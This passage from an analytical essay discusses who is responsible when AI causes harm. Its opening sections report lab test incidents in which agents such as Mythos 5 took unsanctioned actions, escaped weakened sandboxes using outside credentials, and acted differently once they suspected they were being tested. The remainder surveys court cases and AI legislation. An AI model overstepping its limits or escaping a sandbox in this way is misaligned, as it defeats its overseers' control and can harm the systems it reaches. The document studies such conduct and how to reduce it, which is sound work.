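The incidents may not have been independent, though. According to the report that Willison quotes, the contractor Irregular was involved in the incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. If Irregular's test environments were the shared cause, it would be wrong to conclude that "AI is breaking into companies" because several labs had the same problem. The cause could also be something deeper the labs share, such as training that rewards models for finishing a task by almost any means. The list of incidents isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

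The companies' incident counts also lack a common denominator, so they can't be compared as rates. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six runs out of the 141,006 it had reviewed, and its first search missed a fourth. A lab that searches harder will find more incidents, so the number each company announces is a poor measure of how its models behave. Even if several labs failed to monitor their tests, each lab made its own decision not to monitor them.

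A better way to compare different developers' models is to give them the same test. AISI's *Incident Report* comes close, because the institute ran seven models under broadly similar conditions, with open internet access and the filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of runs in which Mythos 5 went too far.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
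|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The failure occurred in 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 and 3% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests something particular to Mythos 5. But the runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent thought it could only succeed by going beyond the task. These setup errors don't fully explain the failure, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

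Mythos 5 also looks unusual among Anthropic's own models. In 150 runs of a simulated version of the exercises, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. The rate was 21% for the earlier Opus 4.6, and 31% and 33% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 was much worse than its predecessors, and Anthropic then corrected much of the problem.

The most striking fall is in a test called Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives models routine work in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach, and leaves something useful outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in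 3.1%. The same company made both models, and the rate fell by more than 90% within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such behaviour is inherent to AI.

The comparison still doesn't prove that a particular decision caused the fall. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, Anthropic suspects that training on boundaries helped but has not fully established why the newer models do better. The size of the fall also depends on what counts as failure. On a narrower definition, which counts only the use of outside resources without reasonable authorisation, the rate fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. On a broader one, which also counts reaching or trying to reach outside, the newest models still failed in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Because every model in the comparison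 was Anthropic's, the figures also can't show whether competitors improved as much over the same months, perhaps because all developers had learned from the same incidents.

The newer models may also be better at recognising tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in a separate, broader audit, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better. But suspecting that nothing is real can make it behave worse, as in the hacking exercises, where models took harmful actions after concluding that some or all of what they encountered was fake.

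One comparison by Anthropic avoids several of these problems. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and continued training it with a larger set of exercises in respecting limits. They then scored it and the released Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The released model averaged about 4.1 and the one with more exercises about 2.8. Choices about training can very probably explain the gap, because both models began from the same partly trained model and so don't differ in design. The experiment was small, with 12 scenarios graded by an AI model, and it measured how the models reasoned rather than whether they broke into anything.

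People can change an agent's instructions and checks as well as its training. According to 杨, instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report when it lacked permission cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic combined such instructions with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action, the rate of unauthorised use for Mythos 5, which had done so badly in the other tests, fell from 25.8% to 0.1%. A company that deploys an agent, such as Tillbrook, usually writes some of the agent's instructions and decides which checks to switch on. Tillbrook could therefore be partly responsible if the agent oversteps, even if Corvane trained it badly.

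## What courts and legislatures have decided

A court hearing the warfarin case must decide whether Corvane, Tillbrook or both owe the customer money, regardless of how newspapers described the case. It can't order the chatbot to pay, so "the AI did it" is a poor legal defence, and companies have rarely tried it. Stronger defences include arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that the user caused it. To rebut these arguments, a claimant needs evidence of what particular people decided.

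### What the customer has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the customer must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. In a product liability claim, he must prove a defect instead of a breach.

| What he must prove | Corvane's decisions that bear on it | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Releasing a chatbot that answers medical questions | The original test plan, which shows that Corvane saw a risk |
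| Breach | Cutting the tests from eight weeks to three | Schedules, emails, evidence of how competitors test |
| Or a defect | Leaving out a refusal to advise on drug combinations | The model itself, design documents, earlier complaints |
| Causation | Dropping the medical tests | The draft test questions, Corvane's response to other failed tests, the chat log |
| Damage | None | Hospital records and bills |

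The dropped tests are good evidence of a breach but may not help prove causation, because they might not have caught the mistake. A defect claim avoids part of this problem. The customer's lawyers could ask the chatbot the warfarin question a thousand times and count the dangerous answers, without knowing about any meeting at Corvane. But they would need the version the customer used, and Corvane may have replaced the chatbot several times before the case reaches court.

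*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) says that courts ask which people made which decisions and under what obligations. The paper matches developers with product liability, deployers with negligence, and users with contributory negligence, which reduces what a careless victim can recover. In real cases these categories overlap, because claimants often sue a developer for both negligence and a defective product.

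A defendant accused of letting a machine override doctors may find it more useful to say that its staff made the decisions. In 2023, families of dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. They alleged that the company knew 90% of its denials were wrong and kept using the algorithm because fewer than 1% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision.

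### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known case of a company trying to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said involved Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduced fare after booking. Another page on the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused to refund the difference. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

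In the passage of *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* quoted by Low (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal concluded that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That description is often attributed to Air Canada, but it was the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website".

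According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. He proved this with a screenshot of the chat and the page that contradicted it, without any record of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot.

The case was simple partly because Moffatt sued the company whose website he had used. Tillbrook is in the same position as Air Canada, so the ruling would help the customer against Tillbrook more than against Corvane. The ruling carries little weight elsewhere. Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

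### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. That October she sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the order indicates which facts would matter but does not establish what happened.

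The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. American courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products. Judge Anne Conway therefore separated the allegations about what the characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, from those about how the company had designed the app. Garcia alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from such design defects, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She added that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged defects.

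Under this ruling, the choice between agentive and developer-specific framing has legal consequences. "The chatbot told him he could take ibuprofen" sounds like a complaint about words, while "Corvane released a chatbot with no safeguard for drug combinations" is a complaint about design, so a good lawyer would plead the second. Corvane could reply that the second complaint only rewords the first, because the design's only fault is that it produces bad sentences. Garcia's complaint about age checks was easier to separate from the characters' messages.

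Conway also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because the defendants, by releasing the app to the public, created a foreseeable risk that they could control. In finding this duty adequately alleged, she did not consider whether a competitor would have released something similar, although that replaceability argument might matter to a philosopher assessing the founders' choice.

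One of the claims against Google, for aiding and abetting, required Google to have actually known that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Garcia alleged that Google staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA, a model its founders had worked on while at Google, and that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway found that these allegations, if true, could support the inference that Google knew. This gives companies a reason to avoid careful internal research, since it can later become evidence against them. That reason is weaker under strict product liability, which doesn't require knowledge of the defect.

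Google objected that five of the eight claims against it referred to all the defendants as one. Judge Conway thought the complaint "not a model of clarity" but let it stand because it gave each defendant adequate notice of the claims against it. A plaintiff can evidently start with a fairly loose account of who did what, though she would need a more exact one by trial.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the companies did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. In *Addiction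 Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman had warned that early wins like this one might give claimants "false hope". Other judges can follow Conway's order but don't have to.

### California bars the excuse

California has banned by statute the kind of argument Air Canada made. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil suits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. These defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers both Corvane and Tillbrook. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

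The law removes an excuse but doesn't create a duty, and it doesn't make anyone pay automatically. The customer still has to prove his case under the ordinary rules, including one that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also keeps other defences open. Corvane could still argue:

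- that it didn't cause the injury, for instance because he had taken the ibuprofen before he asked;
- that nobody could have foreseen this kind of answer;
- that other people were at fault, such as Tillbrook for removing a warning, or the customer for ignoring his doctor;
- any other recognised defence, such as that he sued too late.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its scope depends on how judges treat foreseeability. Corvane may not argue that the chatbot did this by itself, but it may argue that no one could have expected the chatbot to do this. The two arguments sound alike, and the second is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Unlike the first, however, it depends on evidence, so the customer can answer it with Corvane's original test plan.

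Comparative fault could cost the customer more. AB 316 stops Corvane from blaming the chatbot, but jurors can still blame the customer for trusting it. The statute lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity", a phrase that probably doesn't include a chatbot, so California jurors would be in much the same position as the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study, who could not assign any fault to the AI. If a jury valued the customer's losses at $200,000 and moved 15 percentage points of fault from the chatbot to him, he would lose $30,000.

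### The claims against OpenAI

OpenAI's known defences are mostly of the kinds that AB 316 permits. In its reply to Adam Raine's parents, it blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, which is an argument about causation and the victim's fault. In Florida, where California's statute doesn't apply, a woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI doesn't need to say that ChatGPT acted on its own to make either defence.

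The number of claims against OpenAI is growing quickly. A Lebanese father's suit over his 15-year-old son's death is one of 33 coordinated cases against the company in San Francisco, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 1 December 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their complaints share long identical passages. The states' suits are therefore not independent judgments that OpenAI broke the law.

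None of these cases appears to have produced a verdict. Scott Winters's suit over ChatGPT's medical advice is the most similar to the warfarin case. Winters lives in Florida but sued in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, so OpenAI can't plead that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously. But he will probably have to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice, and no internal OpenAI document can prove that.

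### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the previous directive, from 1985. The new one states that it is, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer must compensate people for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defect, even if it wasn't careless. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

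A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- *Disclosure.* Once he has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence that it has, with protection for trade secrets.
- *Presumed defect.* The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
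- *Presumed causation.* If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- *Technical complexity.* If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. Suppose the customer lives in Lyon and sues Corvane, using his chat log and hospital records as evidence. If Corvane refuses to produce its test plans, the court will presume that the chatbot was defective. Internal bleeding is a typical result of combining warfarin with ibuprofen, so the court would probably presume causation too. To rebut that, Corvane would have to show, for example, that he had taken the ibuprofen before he opened the app. If Tillbrook sold the app under its own name, it could also count as a manufacturer,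 and the customer could claim full compensation from either company.

Corvane could also argue that the harm came from information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in 2021 under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbal remedy for joint pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed it had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because the software itself generates the advice, so a court could call a dangerous answer a malfunction. No court has settled this, and Conway's distinction between design and ideas leaves a similar question open in Florida.

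Disclosure only covers evidence that exists. Corvane cancelled its medical tests, so it has no results to disclose, but the original schedule and the email that changed it would still help the customer. Corvane might also argue that the science of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can generally permit this defence, but Corvane's plan to look for dangerous medical advice would make it hard to believe.

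The directive doesn't cover some losses, such as those of a woman rejected by a biased hiring program. A proposed second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with such claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did or failed to do. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it expected no agreement. A European who sues over carelessness, for instance because Tillbrook gave one pharmacist several hundred conversations to check, must therefore rely on national rules, which differ by country.

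### The Commission's powers over developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models. It can require documents, evaluate a model and order changes, even if no one has sued. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules or for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions, but it must first find that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it a chance to respond.

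These powers fit Bovens's definition of accountability, but they would probably not help the customer on warfarin much. The extra duties for the most advanced models concern large-scale dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological risks, cyber offence and loss of control among these dangers, but does not list errors like a wrong answer about ibuprofen.

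The models that entered real systems during tests are a better fit. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July. Both handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Before August the office could only ask for information, not require it, so the change in its powers mattered within weeks.

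Sources differ on whether this is an investigation. In October, the summary of Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU "is investigating" both companies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. But a Commission spokesperson quoted in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, then, the Commission had requested information but had not announced a case.

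The companies may have a good legal defense. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. This exemption is meant to keep the law from undermining research, according to the recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, because they happened during tests.

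But the exemption covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it fits Anthropic's unreleased research model better than any model the company was already selling in Europe when it ran the test. Under the Act, providers of the most advanced models must also assess systemic risks that may stem from the models' "development", as well as from their sale or use. This supports the theory of Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

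The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the internet is a real-world setting. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does deliberately to gather data, and the labs thought they were running simulations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued more broadly that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. That argument would cover an agent doing a lab's everyday work more easily than one being tested.

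If the Commission brings a case, the requirement of intention or negligence will direct attention to what people did. The Commission would have to ask who checked the connection to the internet, what the lab had told its contractor, and why nobody was watching. Descriptions such as "the model went rogue" or "a misconfiguration occurred" wouldn't answer these questions.

### Who reads the news

Courts can therefore hold a company responsible even when every headline blames its chatbot. But someone has to bring the case, and the people who decide whether to sue, prosecute or legislate hear about AI harms in much the same way as everyone else.

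*Litigation Case Study*, by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group involved in the Garcia case, reports that seven states introduced bills on chatbots in the 2025 session. It says the bills reflect changing narratives spurred by high-profile cases. The group has an interest in crediting the lawsuits, and some of the bills might have been introduced anyway. But the Garcia lawsuit reached legislators directly at least once, when Garcia testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025. Her written testimony drew on documents from her case (Garcia, 2025).

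Legislators can describe a harm as something AI did and still pass a law aimed at developers. When the governor signed AB 316, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, warned of cases "where AI has coaxed children into self-harm". Her statement, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), names no company. Yet her bill bars companies from using almost the same claim, that AI caused the harm, as a defence. Krell, at least, treated harm done by AI as a reason to hold its makers to account.

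Prosecutors respond to earlier cases as well as to stories about AI. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that a large settlement with Meta in August may have encouraged the attorneys general to sue OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled, and the Meta case had shown that such claims could succeed. Public anger probably matters to the attorneys general too, since all eight are elected.

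Killoran and Park think officials should study public blame instead of dismissing it as scapegoating. If people say "I don't know how it works", the company may have explained too little. If they say "I couldn't change what it decided", the company may have taken too much control away from them. Such complaints could help an investigator decide where to start, but they can also reflect wording the complainants recently read, and they don't show which company made which decision.

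The AI Office has opened a tool for complaints about alleged breaches by the providers it supervises. The customer on warfarin might not know that Corvane is the provider, because the app he used had Tillbrook's name on it. A separate tool lets people who work with providers report possible violations confidentially. The engineer who took the medical tests off Corvane's schedule would know the company, the date and who gave the instruction, but might not know that a customer had been hurt.
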